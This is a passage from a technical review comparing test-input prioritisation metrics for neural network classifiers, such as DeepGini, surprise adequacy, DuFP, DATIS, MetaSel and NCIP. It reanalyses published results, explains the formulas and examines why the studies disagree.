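| Film reviews, original | 0.735 | 0.662 | 56% | 39% |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | 0.689 | 0.652 | 47% | 38% |

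Corruption doesn't affect the gap between DeepGini and DSA consistently. On MNIST it hurts DSA much more than DeepGini, while on Fashion-MNIST DeepGini loses nearly all of its lead.

### DSA's lead in the study by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 networks in 30 settings, each a combination of a network, a test pool and a type of shift (or none). DSA and DeepGini do not apply to the eight settings that involve steering angles. The other 22 are classification tasks on digits, film reviews and Android apps. Testing the applicable metrics at four budgets from 50 to 200 inputs gave 1,640 combinations of metric, setting and budget. They ran methods with a random element three times and deterministic ones once.

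In each setting, a statistical test sorted the metrics into groups with clearly different results. DSA was in the best group in 21 of the 22 classification settings. With a mean budget of 125, it found 105.11 mispredictions on average, compared with 59.14 for DeepGini and 58.60 for entropy. Without the malware detectors, DSA averaged 101.5 and DeepGini 66.8.

| Pool | Network | Random | DeepGini | DSA |
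|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | LeNet-1 | 6.75 | 68.75 | 45.25 |
| Digits, original | LeNet-4 | 4.50 | 62.25 | 78.50 |
| Digits, original | LeNet-5 | 1.00 | 51.25 | 59.75 |
| Digits, half corrupted | LeNet-5 | 14.25 | 76.75 | 115.00 |
| Digits, half adversarial | LeNet-5 | 61.25 | 118.25 | 125.00 |
| Digits, label shift | LeNet-5 | 1.75 | 46.75 | 55.25 |
| Digits, half from EMNIST | LeNet-5 | 9.50 | 69.00 | 119.75 |
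| Film reviews, original | Transformer | 18.00 | 62.75 | 118.75 |
| Film reviews, half corrupted | Transformer | 34.75 | 61.25 | 120.75 |
| Film reviews, half adversarial | Transformer | 39.00 | 63.75 | 120.50 |
| Film reviews, label shift | Transformer | 29.00 | 66.00 | 119.00 |

The single exception is LeNet-1, the smallest of the digit networks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of metrics barely changes with the type of shift, so testers need not choose a new metric for each one. The table supports this for the order of DSA and DeepGini, but the size of DSA's lead varies between pools. With LeNet-5, DSA finds 17% more mispredictions than DeepGini on the original digits, 50% more on the corrupted pool and 74% more on the EMNIST pool. On the adversarial pool the lead is only 6%, because almost all of DeepGini's selections there are already mispredictions. With the film-review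 transformer, DSA finds nearly twice as many as DeepGini on every pool except one that mixes in customer reviews from another source, where DSA finds 82.25 and DeepGini about 64.

DSA does more than recognise shifted inputs. It finds 115 errors among 125 selections from the corrupted pool and almost 120 among 125 from the EMNIST pool, whereas a metric that only separated shifted from original images would find fewer than 20 in either case.

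Zhang and colleagues use these results to advise testers of classifiers to prioritise highly surprising inputs. Their counts support that advice for DSA but not for LSA, which found fewer mispredictions than random selection in at least nine of the 15 digit and film-review settings. On the original film reviews with the transformer, LSA found 8.5 mispredictions, random selection 18 and DSA 118.75. The rarity of an activation trace can't by itself explain why DSA is effective, because LSA measures that rarity directly.

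The 22 settings are also not fully independent, because they use only nine classifiers, and LeNet-5 and the transformer account for five settings each. The statistical test treats the results at the four budgets as separate observations, although a ranking metric's top 100 inputs include its top 50.

Zhang and colleagues list the transformer as 42.89% accurate on the adversarial film-review pool, so random selection should find about 71 mispredictions per 125 labels. It found 39, which implies an accuracy of about 69%. The listed figure may describe a different mix of inputs, but the discrepancy does not affect the comparison between metrics on that pool.

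### Near-random surprise in the comparison by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues ranked the inputs in 18 pools, made up of a clean, a corrupted and an adversarial version of each of six datasets. The last two datasets in the table are text collections, AGNews (news articles in four categories) and DBPedia (Wikipedia descriptions in 14 categories). Each cell gives DeepGini's APFD, then that of the best surprise metric on that pool.

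| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 / 0.555 | 0.548 / 0.507 | 0.516 / 0.526 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 / 0.530 | 0.701 / 0.520 | 0.496 / 0.518 |
| SVHN | 0.887 / 0.537 | 0.878 / 0.524 | 0.503 / 0.513 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.869 / 0.569 | 0.860 / 0.562 | 0.843 / 0.563 |
| AGNews | 0.851 / 0.614 | 0.732 / 0.567 | 0.758 / 0.530 |
| DBPedia | 0.907 / 0.545 | 0.807 / 0.524 | 0.827 / 0.509 |

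On clean data, DeepGini achieves 68% to 83% of the possible improvement over random order, while the best surprise metric achieves 7% to 24%. The version of DSA in this comparison scores between 0.493 and 0.505 on all 15 pools for which Li and colleagues report it.

On three of the adversarial pools, DeepGini scores at or near chance, with 0.516 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.496 on CIFAR-10 and 0.503 on SVHN. These scores are well below what a perfect ranking could achieve. Li and colleagues give accuracies only for the clean data, but half of each pool consists of ordinary test inputs. Even if every adversarial image fooled the network, the error rates would be about 54%, 60% and 52%, respectively, so a perfect ranking would score at least 0.73, 0.70 and 0.74.

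### Raw surprise and surprise coverage

Li and colleagues converted the surprise scores into surprise coverage instead of ranking inputs by the raw scores. They then ordered the inputs greedily, always adding the one that contributed the most new coverage. They took this procedure from Weiss and Tonella, who divided the range of scores into 1,000 buckets.

The greedy method takes one input from each occupied bucket, and after at most 1,000 inputs nothing left in the pool can add coverage. The order of the remaining inputs has nothing to do with their surprise. If that order is effectively random, then

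$$APFD \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - f}{2}$$

where $f$ is the share of the pool that the greedy method placed before it ran out of buckets, and $q$ is the share of all mispredictions among those inputs. For the 10,000 images of Fashion-MNIST, $f$ is at most 10%, and for the 70,000 texts of DBPedia it is at most 1.4%. Suppose the first tenth of the Fashion-MNIST ranking contained a fifth of all mispredictions, twice its fair share. The APFD would still be only 0.55, which is about what the best surprise metric scored there.

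On the original MNIST images, Weiss and Tonella found that DSA scored 0.925 when they ranked by raw surprise and roughly 0.65 when they used coverage. (Elsewhere they call the coverage versions only mildly inferior, which doesn't fit a gap this large.) The near-random values in the 2026 comparison are therefore weak evidence against raw DSA.

Some of those values may instead come from failed density estimates. LSA and its per-class version have the same APFD to three decimals on all three SVHN pools and all three AGNews pools, although two different metrics should rarely produce the same ranking. They would match if the density estimate failed and every input received the same score. Weiss and Tonella's code returns a surprise of 0 when its estimate fails, but it is unclear whether something similar happened in Li and colleagues' experiments.

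But coverage can't explain the rest of the disagreement. Weiss and Tonella ranked by raw DSA, as Zhang and colleagues did, and DeepGini outperformed it on all eight pools.

### Whole rankings and the first 200 labels

The two teams that used raw DSA evaluated it differently. Weiss and Tonella scored complete rankings with APFD, while Zhang and colleagues counted errors among the first 50 to 200 inputs. A metric can do very well on that count and badly on APFD.

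On the film reviews, a metric can find many mispredictions within a small budget and still have a low APFD. Weiss and Tonella's transformer is wrong on about 16% of the original reviews, or some 4,070 of 25,000. A metric that put 200 mispredictions in the first 200 places and left the other reviews in random order would have a perfect count at every budget Zhang and colleagues used, but its APFD by the formula above would be only 0.52. Even with 800 mispredictions in the first 1,000 places, it would score 0.58. DSA could therefore score 0.662, below DeepGini's 0.735, and still put almost nothing but errors at the top of its list.

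DSA may do worse further down its ranking. Zhang and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with budgets from 500 to 1,000 reviews. The share of errors among DSA's selections fell from 95% at the small budgets to 81%, while DeepGini's fell only from 50% to 47%. If DSA kept declining faster, DeepGini could overtake it in a ranking of all 25,000 reviews.

This may be the most important difference between the two studies, and it would be easy to check. Weiss and Tonella released the priorities their metrics assigned, so anyone could count the errors among the 200 highest-priority inputs. Until someone does, their results show only that DeepGini ranks a whole pool better, which matters little to a team that can label only 200 inputs.

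### Layers and training runs

DSA also depends on which activations go into the trace. Zhang and colleagues give their choice of layers only in their online code repository. Li and colleagues report that their version of DSA used all intermediate activations, while some of their other surprise metrics used a single layer. So the two teams probably did not compute DSA on comparable traces.

Kim and colleagues found that no layer is reliably the best for DSA, so using a different layer could plausibly move DSA from behind DeepGini to ahead of it. Whether it does is unknown, but computing DSA for each layer of the same networks on the same pools would show this.

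Randomness in training is a weaker explanation for the disagreement. Over 100 training runs, Weiss and Tonella found that DeepGini had a large lead over DSA in APFD, which was highly significant after correcting for 741 pairwise comparisons between metrics. Zhang and colleagues seem to have trained each network once, so an unlucky run might explain why DSA loses on LeNet-1 and wins on LeNet-4. But luck can hardly explain the results on film reviews, where DSA found between 116.25 and 124 errors with each of four differently designed networks.

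### What goes into the pool

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods with promising results had been tested only in simple scenarios. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hu and Guo's team tested selection metrics on harder data, including inputs that a network classifies correctly but with low certainty. An uncertainty metric such as DeepGini ranks these inputs high, so testers label them without finding errors. DeepGini will therefore look worse on a pool with many such inputs than on one where nearly all correct predictions are confident.

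Some differences between studies probably arise because they test on different mixes of clean and corrupted images. DeepGini scored 0.724 on corrupted Fashion-MNIST in Weiss and Tonella's study but 0.548 in Li and colleagues' later comparison, which took its corrupted images from the set Weiss and Tonella had published. Weiss and Tonella mixed the corrupted images with an equal number of clean ones, while Li and colleagues describe such mixing only for their adversarial pools. In a mixed pool, DeepGini can score well partly by ranking corrupted images the network is unsure about above clean images it classifies confidently, which is impossible when every image is corrupted. The studies also used different networks, so the mix may not account for the whole gap.

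Differences in the shifted data don't explain why DSA beats DeepGini in one study and loses in another. Weiss and Tonella, like Zhang and colleagues, mixed original and corrupted inputs half and half and tested MNIST with corrupted digits. Both studies also tested a transformer on the original IMDb reviews, which include no shifted inputs.

### How far an attack goes

Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial images because they considered such images unfair to surprise and coverage metrics. Many attacks change an image only enough for a wrong class to overtake the right one, which leaves the two probabilities nearly tied. DeepGini and the other uncertainty metrics detect these near-ties. DeepGini's APFD was above 0.98 in the original experiments on adversarial MNIST images and 0.878 on Weiss and Tonella's corrupted pool.

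Their argument also fits the results of Ma and colleagues, whose correlations for uncertainty metrics rose when they added adversarial images to real ones. Li and colleagues found the reverse on their three small image datasets, where DeepGini performed at or near chance on adversarial pools. This is probably because some attacks keep altering an image after the network already misclassifies it. The network can then become as confident in the wrong class as it usually is in the right one, so its output probabilities no longer distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

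The strength of an attack probably depends more on how much it was allowed to change an image than on which attack it was. Li and colleagues used five attacks on their images: FGSM, BIM, PGD, and two that look for small changes, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues used the first three, and DeepGini did very well on their adversarial digits.

The strength of the shift also varied within the comparison by Li and colleagues. On the adversarial ImageNet-100 pool, the best APFD of any method is 0.851, which is possible only if at most 30% of the pool is mispredicted. The ordinary half has an error rate of about 11%, so the network mispredicted fewer than half of the adversarial images. DeepGini's score of 0.843 on this pool was therefore measured under a much milder shift than its 0.503 on SVHN.

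Reversing the ranking from another metric, KMNC, would have found errors that DeepGini missed on the small images. Li and colleagues also ranked each pool by KMNC, scoring inputs one at a time. On adversarial Fashion-MNIST this gave an APFD of 0.267, far below chance. Reversing a ranking turns an APFD of $a$ into $1 - a$, so the reversed ranking would have scored 0.733, more than any method in the comparison. The reversed scores on CIFAR-10 (0.664) and SVHN (0.725) would also have been the highest. An input gets a low KMNC score when many of its activations fall outside the range seen in training, which apparently happens often with adversarial images. But a tester could not have known in advance to reverse the ranking, and on ImageNet-100 the reversed ranking would have been worse than random.

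A high share of errors in a small selection doesn't show that a metric can find most of the errors in the pool. In Zhang and colleagues' pool of adversarial digits, LeNet-5 misclassifies about 5,000 of 10,000 images. DeepGini could find 118 errors among 125 selections if the network was nearly undecided between classes on a few hundred of those 5,000, even if it was confidently wrong on all the others.

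### DSA on two-class film reviews

The results of Zhang and colleagues are hardest to explain on the original film reviews. The transformer classifies 87.57% of the 25,000 reviews correctly and mispredicts about 3,100. Of the 125 reviews DeepGini selects, an average of 62.75 (50.2%) are mispredicted, close to the limit of $1 - 1/K$, or 50%, for a calibrated two-class network. DSA selects the same number of reviews and finds an average of 118.75 mispredictions (95%).

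Closeness to the decision boundary, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for DSA's success, can't fully explain it. They reason that DSA compares an input's distances to neighbours of the same class and of other classes, and that inputs near the boundary are more likely to be misclassified. But DeepGini already selects the reviews closest to the boundary, as measured by the network's own probabilities, and the network classifies half of them correctly. Unfamiliarity wouldn't be enough either. The network may do no better than chance on a review that resembles nothing in the training data, but with two classes it would still be right about half the time. Since 19 out of 20 of DSA's selections are misclassified, DSA must pick up evidence that the other class is correct.

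When the network calls a review positive, a high DSA score means that the review's activation trace is far from those of all the training reviews the network also calls positive, compared with the usual distance between the two classes. High scores can indicate errors this reliably only if the trace's position among its neighbours contains information about the true label that the network's final layers fail to use.

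If so, DSA could correct the network as well as test it, because reversing a wrong prediction in a two-class task makes it right. At the larger budgets, an average of 610 of DSA's 750 selections were errors. Reversing all 750 predictions would fix those 610 and make 140 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 470. That would raise accuracy on the pool from 87.57% to about 89.45% without retraining.

That is possible in principle, because an earlier layer may well hold information that later layers discard. But the network would have to discard a lot of useful information, and so would the other three film-review networks.

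The remaining possible explanation is a difference in implementation. Two versions of DSA are in use, and Ma and colleagues chose the same one as Asgari and colleagues, which measures both distances from the new input. But either version defines "the same class" by the network's prediction, so either would need the unused information just described.

It matters more whether the code takes the new input's class from the prediction or from the true label. The earlier example had two training traces, a cat at (0, 0) and a dog at (10, 0). Suppose a new picture has the trace (9, 0) and the network predicts "dog". With the predicted class, the nearest trace of the same class is the dog's, at a distance of 1, and the original formula gives 1/10 = 0.1 whether the picture really shows a dog or a cat. With the true class, the score is still 0.1 for a dog but 9/10 = 0.9 for a cat. This score would push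 mispredictions to the top of the list, but a tester could not use it because it requires labeling every input first, which test selection is meant to avoid.

The original definition, which Zhang and colleagues say they followed, uses the predicted class. Their article mentions only same-class and different-class neighbours and leaves implementation details to their public code. It is unclear whether that code uses the predicted or the true class, and the error counts don't resolve this. With LeNet-1, for example, DSA found only 45.25 errors against DeepGini's 68.75, which would be surprising if DSA had access to the true labels. Independently recalculating DSA with predicted classes on the same four film-review networks would show whether the 95% figure holds.

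## Why do uncertainty metrics miss confident errors, and do combined metrics fix this?

A network can be wrong about an input and still give its prediction a probability of 0.99. DeepGini, entropy, margin and maximum probability all place such a confident error near the bottom of the ranking, where a tester with a small budget never gets to it. The cause is the way a classifier computes its probabilities. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities:

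$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. With two classes, logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of -8 and -10. This is one reason why *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) uses logits instead of probabilities to select tests.

Probabilities also become more extreme with distance from the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie. In a two-class network, the difference between the logits is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary in the last hidden layer's activation space. If the predicted class gets a probability of 0.73 for an input one unit from the boundary, it gets 0.99995 for an input ten units away on the same side, whether or not any training example lies nearby. An image unlike anything in the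 training set can therefore get a near-certain prediction that may well be wrong.

### Ambiguity and atypicality

Li and colleagues use "ambiguity" for closeness to a boundary and "atypicality" for distance from the training data. They illustrate the difference with two moons, a standard toy dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. Their test points come partly from the crescents and partly from a shifted distribution.

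A measure of ambiguity is high in the gap between the crescents and catches the errors there, but it is low far from the boundary, even in empty regions where the model misclassifies shifted points. A measure of atypicality is high in those empty regions but too low near the boundary, where both classes have plenty of training points. Adding the two gives a score that is low only on the crescents.

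Margin and maximum probability both measure ambiguity, because both depend only on the output probabilities. Li and colleagues describe margin as a measure of ambiguity and maximum probability as a measure of atypicality, but their results don't support that distinction. The APFD values of the two metrics differ by less than 0.003 on each of the 18 pools.

Combining uncertainty with distance from the training data would still miss some confident errors. An attack can change an image until its activations look like those of ordinary training images from the wrong class. The image then lies far from the decision boundary and close to the training data, so neither measure would flag it.

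### Ranking and calibration

A confident error harms test selection only if many correct predictions have lower confidence, because selection depends on ranking errors above correct predictions. Suppose a network is right on 90% of a pool and gives 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.95 to every error. It is badly overconfident, but ranking inputs from lowest to highest maximum probability still puts all the errors first. A second network that is also right 90% of the time but gives 0.90 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities are useless for choosing what to label.

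Recalibration therefore may not help a tester at all. Any correction that replaces each top probability through a fixed increasing function (0.99 becomes 0.80, 0.95 becomes 0.70) doesn't change the order of the inputs. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the logits by the same number. This can't change the order when there are two classes either, but it can when there are three or more, though usually not by much. For example, with three classes, suppose one input's top logit leads the others by 2 and 28, and another input's top logit leads both others by 3.2. Their maximum probabilities are 0.88 and 0.92. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.71, which reverses the order.

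Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared selection metrics on networks trained with two techniques that improve calibration. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, and label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. Their method, which combines the network's margin with a second signal, remained competitive on these networks. But both techniques change how the network learns, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of using a different network.

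Evidence of how well confidence orders inputs after the data have shifted is more useful to a tester. Corruption reduced DeepGini's share of the possible improvement over random order on all four of Weiss and Tonella's datasets, and adversarial attacks can reduce it far more. Liu and colleagues report RAUC scores for six image networks on clean data and on sets made up of adversarial images. RAUC is the ratio of areas that Byun and colleagues also used, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On average, DeepGini achieved about 76% of the possible improvement over random order on clean data and about 37% on adversarial data (calculated from Liu and colleagues' scores for DeepGini and random selection).

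Confident errors mostly lower an uncertainty metric's score further down the ranking. On the adversarial sets, DeepGini scored 0.964 for the first 500 inputs, close to perfect. But random selection scored 0.795 because most of the images fooled the networks, so even a weak metric would have done well.

### Pools built to defeat the metrics

In 2023, Hu and colleagues built pools with two types of image on which a classifier's confidence and correctness disagree. They generated the images using ten classifiers, two for each of five datasets, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters images and keeps the most promising versions. The first type had to be classified correctly but with uncertainty, which on the ten-class datasets meant a top probability of at most 0.5 and a lead over the runner-up of at most 0.01. The second type had to be confidently wrong, with a probability above 0.95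 for the wrong class (0.5 on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes). They added as many generated images as the tester could select for labelling, which was 10% of the original test set.

The table shows average TRC over the ten networks. The last column shows the share of the added confident errors that each method found. PRIMA makes small changes to the input and the network and learns from how the prediction changes. ATS selects for varied patterns among the three highest probabilities, and TestRank learns from a graph that links similar inputs.

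| Method | Original pool | With uncertain correct inputs | With confident errors | Added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
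| TestRank | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Maximum probability had the largest drop, 86.85%, on the pools with uncertain but correct inputs, where it did worse than random selection. This follows almost directly from the experiment's design, because the algorithm generated enough images with a very low maximum probability to use up the whole budget. The result shows how badly a metric can fail in the worst case, but not how often a real pool looks like this.

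In the pools with added confident errors, DeepGini and maximum probability found practically none of those errors, whereas random selection found 9%. But their TRC fell partly because its denominator grew. LeNet-5 makes about 113 errors on the 10,000 original MNIST images. With 1,000 labels, DeepGini found about 107 of them, a TRC of 0.95. After Hu and colleagues added 1,000 confident errors, finding the same 107 gives a TRC of about 0.11, which matches the value they report. On CIFAR-100, where the original errors already exceeded the budget, DeepGini's TRC values stayed at 0.79 and 0.63. Confident errors thus leave the rest of an uncertainty ranking intact, but a tester who relies on that ranking doesn't learn that they exist.

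DSA's fall to the level of random selection is harder to accept. DSA scores each input against the training data alone, so adding images to the pool can't change the scores of the old ones. Any added error that enters the top 1,000 counts as an error found, so the total at a fixed budget can't go down. Yet on one CIFAR-100 network DSA's TRC fell from 0.74 to 0.34. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added images disturbed the map of distances, but a difference in how they ran DSA on the two pools seems more likely.

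The study reports an average drop of 39.80% for confident errors. That figure uses original TRC values of 0.93 for MCP and 0.76 for TestRank, but the study elsewhere gives these values as 0.47 and 0.25. With the lower values, average TRC falls by about 35%.

### What the newer methods add

If the output probabilities can't separate confident errors from confident correct predictions, a better metric has to get its information somewhere else. Newer methods differ mainly in where they look for it:

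| Method | What it needs besides the network's outputs |
|---|---|
| DuFP | hidden activations and the labelled training data |
| DATIS | hidden activations and the labelled training data |
| Meta-model | several more networks of the same design, and labelled inputs to fit the combination |
| MetaSel | the version of the network from before fine-tuning, and labelled inputs from before and after |
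| NCIP | about 30 copies of the network saved during training |

A team that tests a purchased model through an interface could use none of them.

### DuFP

DuFP, the method that Li and colleagues propose, measures ambiguity and atypicality in the activations of the second-to-last layer. For each input these form a vector $z$, which DuFP rescales to length 1. It groups the training inputs by true label and estimates how densely each class $c$ populates the neighbourhood of $z$:

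$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d \, r_c(z)^d}$$

Here $r_c(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its $k_c$-th nearest neighbour in class $c$, $d$ is the number of activations in $z$, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball with radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The number of neighbours, $k_c = \eta n_c$, is a fixed share $\eta$ of the class size $n_c$. For Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000 training images per class, the default settings give a $k_c$ of about 7. If the seventh neighbour is close, the class is dense around $z$.

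Multiplying each density by the class's share of the training data, and dividing by the sum over all classes, gives an estimate $\hat P(c \mid z)$ of the probability that the input belongs to class $c$. With $\hat c$ for the predicted class and $c^*$ for its strongest competitor, the two scores are

$$s_{amb} = \frac{\hat P(c^* \mid z)}{\hat P(\hat c \mid z)}, \qquad s_{atyp} = \frac{1}{\hat f(z \mid \hat c)}$$

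Ambiguity exceeds 1 if the neighbourhood favours another class over the prediction. Atypicality is high if training inputs of the predicted class are sparse around $z$, whatever the other classes do. DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the pool, and adds them with weights:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde s_{amb} + \lambda\,\tilde s_{atyp}$$

The default $\lambda$ is 0.2, so ambiguity counts four times as much. If all classes are equally large, the logarithms reduce to $d \log(r_{\hat c}/r_{c^*})$ and $d \log r_{\hat c}$ plus a constant, and the rescaling removes $d$ and the constant. The score then depends only on two distances per input, as in this example of a pool with four inputs:

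| Input | $r_{\hat c}$ | $r_{c^*}$ | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of its class | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Familiar, somewhat ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Far from the training data | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Near the boundary | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Ambiguity alone would rank the familiar input above the one far from the training data, but the combined score reverses that order. The rescaling uses the highest and lowest scores in the pool, so a few extreme inputs can change the balance between the score's two parts for all the others.

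The ambiguity score closely resembles DSA. With equal classes, it orders inputs by $r_{\hat c}/r_{c^*}$, like the version of DSA that measures both distances from the new input, except that it can use a later neighbour than the nearest and groups the training data by true label. On ImageNet-100 the two are even closer, because Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and there are about 1,280 training images per class, so the formula for $k_c$ gives roughly 1, which is the nearest neighbour. DuFP scored 0.874 on the clean pool, while their version of DSA scored 0.502. Comparing distances can evidently rank errors well, so the idea behind DSA is probably not the reason for its near-random results in this study.

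### Where DuFP's gains come from

DuFP had the highest APFD on 14 of the 18 pools and the second highest on the other four. Its average improvement over the uncertainty metrics ranged from 4.6% to 7.9%, and was 5.9% over DeepGini. Its lead over DeepGini varied widely between pools, averaging 0.024 on clean pools, 0.015 on corrupted ones and 0.067 on adversarial ones. More than half of the total lead came from three adversarial pools of small images. The table shows those three pools, the two other pools where another method won, and one where the differences were slight.

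| Pool | DeepGini | DuFP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.516 | 0.668 | neuron coverage, 0.635 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 0.503 | 0.658 | neuron coverage, 0.694 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.496 | 0.556 | PRIMA, 0.564 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 0.548 | 0.559 | RTS, 0.589 |
| DBPedia, clean | 0.907 | 0.956 | DATIS without its second stage, 0.957 |
| ImageNet-100, corrupted | 0.860 | 0.866 | margin, 0.863 |

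On adversarial SVHN, where DeepGini ranks at chance level, DuFP achieves at most about two-thirds of the possible improvement over random order. This is the clearest evidence that hidden activations can reveal errors that are not apparent from the output probabilities. But ranking inputs by neuron coverage alone did better, so the result doesn't clearly support DuFP's particular formula. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks happen to activate rarely used neurons. The same coverage ranking scored 0.319 on clean Fashion-MNIST, far below chance, so a tester would have had to know that the pool was adversarial before choosing it.

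The small lead on corrupted data is more surprising. Corruption should make inputs atypical, and the second score is meant to catch atypical inputs, yet DuFP gains less there than on clean data. The APFD ceiling may explain part of this. Corruption may also mostly push inputs towards a boundary, where ambiguity already catches them. When Li and colleagues increased the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, APFD rose and then gradually declined, and they conclude that ambiguity provides the main signal.

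DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to rank a pool, with most of that time spent extracting activations and searching for neighbours, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second. DuFP also can't handle regression, because it needs a predicted class.

### DATIS and the labels of the neighbours

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, a different team from the one behind DuFP, had already used the training data in a simpler way. Their method, DATIS, finds the $k$ training inputs whose activations are closest to those of the new input and lets them vote for their true labels, with closer neighbours counting more. The support for class $c$ is

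$$p^*_c(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in N_k(x),\; y(t) = c} e^{-\|z(x) - z(t)\|^2 / \tau}}{\sum_{t \in N_k(x)} e^{-\|z(x) - z(t)\|^2 / \tau}}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours and $\tau$ controls how fast a vote loses weight with distance. The score is the support for the best-supported other class divided by the support for the predicted one. A second stage then removes selected inputs that are close to one another and may reveal the same fault.

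Suppose the network predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.98, but cats have 90% of the weight among the neighbours and dogs 10%. The DATIS score is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so this confident error goes to the top of the ranking, whereas DeepGini would put it near the bottom.

But DATIS doesn't measure atypicality. The supports always add up to 1, so the absolute distance to the neighbours largely cancels out, much as the level of the logits does in the softmax. If all the neighbours of an input are dogs and the network predicts "dog", the score is 0, whether the neighbours are close or far away. DATIS can therefore find inputs that lie among training examples of another class, but an input far from all the training data may still get a low score.

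Its developers tested DATIS on eight combinations of data and network and report that it significantly outperformed 15 other approaches.

### Learning to predict errors

Another approach is to train a second, smaller model to predict when the tested network will be wrong. In Demir (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Test Data Selection Through Uncertainty-Based and Data Distribution-Aware Approaches*, this meta-model combines several uncertainty metrics, because each has its own limitations. In the version that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe, it is a logistic regression on two inputs, the tested network's uncertainty $u$ and the number $v$ of ensemble members that predict a different class:

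$$P(\text{misprediction}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 u + w_2 v)}}$$

The weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned from labeled inputs. If the tested network gives "dog" a score of 0.98 but four of five ensemble members predict "cat", $v$ is 4 and the estimated risk rises even though $u$ is small. If all the networks make the same mistake, which could easily happen when they share training data, $v$ is 0 and the risk estimate misses the error. Demir reports that the meta-model outperformed the best existing methods on image classifiers.

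MetaSel replaces the ensemble with a network the team already has. Developers often fine-tune a general model, continuing its training on a smaller set of labelled data from the place where they will use it. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues reason that if the old and new versions disagree about an input, fine-tuning has moved a decision boundary nearby, and errors are more likely there. MetaSel is a small neural network that takes both versions' logits, the differences between those logits, whether the predicted classes match, and two ODIN scores, which estimate how well the input fits each version's training data. It learns from labelled examples how to weight ambiguity, disagreement and atypicality.

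The experiments covered four image datasets, seven types of corruption and three strengths of shift. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues excluded cases where fine-tuning produced poor models, leaving 68 fine-tuned models. They labelled between 1% and 10% of each test set and compared MetaSel with ten other methods. On the 23 models with a medium shift, MetaSel found more mispredictions than every other method in 89 of 92 comparisons and tied in the other three, where TRC was at or near perfect. Its TRC never fell below 0.61. Its advantage was about as large for weak and strong shifts as for medium ones.

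The headline improvements of 28.46% to 56.18% are shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score:

$$Imp = \frac{TRC_{MetaSel} - TRC_{other}}{1 - TRC_{other}}$$

If another method has a TRC of 0.80, an improvement of 30% brings it to 0.86. In plain terms, MetaSel finds 7.5% more mispredictions.

Each network in this study had also been fine-tuned on 6,000 to 20,000 labelled images with the same corruption as the test images. The test data therefore differed from the original training data but hardly at all from the fine-tuning data. The results support using MetaSel to check a network adapted to a known shift, but they provide little evidence about unexpected shifts, which are what testers usually worry about.

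### Instability during training

NCIP, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares the tested network with its checkpoints, which are copies often saved during training. If the predictions for an input keep changing between checkpoints, the final prediction may be wrong even if its probability is high.

The choice of checkpoints draws on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The activations of each class gather around their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles to one another. To measure how far this has gone, NCIP takes the weight vectors of the classes in the last layer, computes the cosine similarity of every pair, and takes the standard deviation of the results. It then scores the pool in three steps:

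1. Start with the final checkpoint and keep adding the one whose collapse measure differs most from those already chosen, until there are 30.
2. For each input, compute the average distance between the final probabilities and those of the chosen checkpoints, $TVD(x) = \frac{1}{2|S|} \sum_{m \in S} \sum_c |p_c^{(m)}(x) - p_c^{(T)}(x)|$, where $S$ is the set of checkpoints and $T$ the final one.
3. Put this instability and the quantity $1 - \text{margin}$ on a common scale and add them.

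If the final checkpoint gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 in a two-class task and an earlier one gave it 0.3, the earlier checkpoint contributes a distance of 0.6. NCIP needs no training data or labels, but it can't help if every checkpoint made the same confident mistake. It also doesn't check whether an input resembles the training data.

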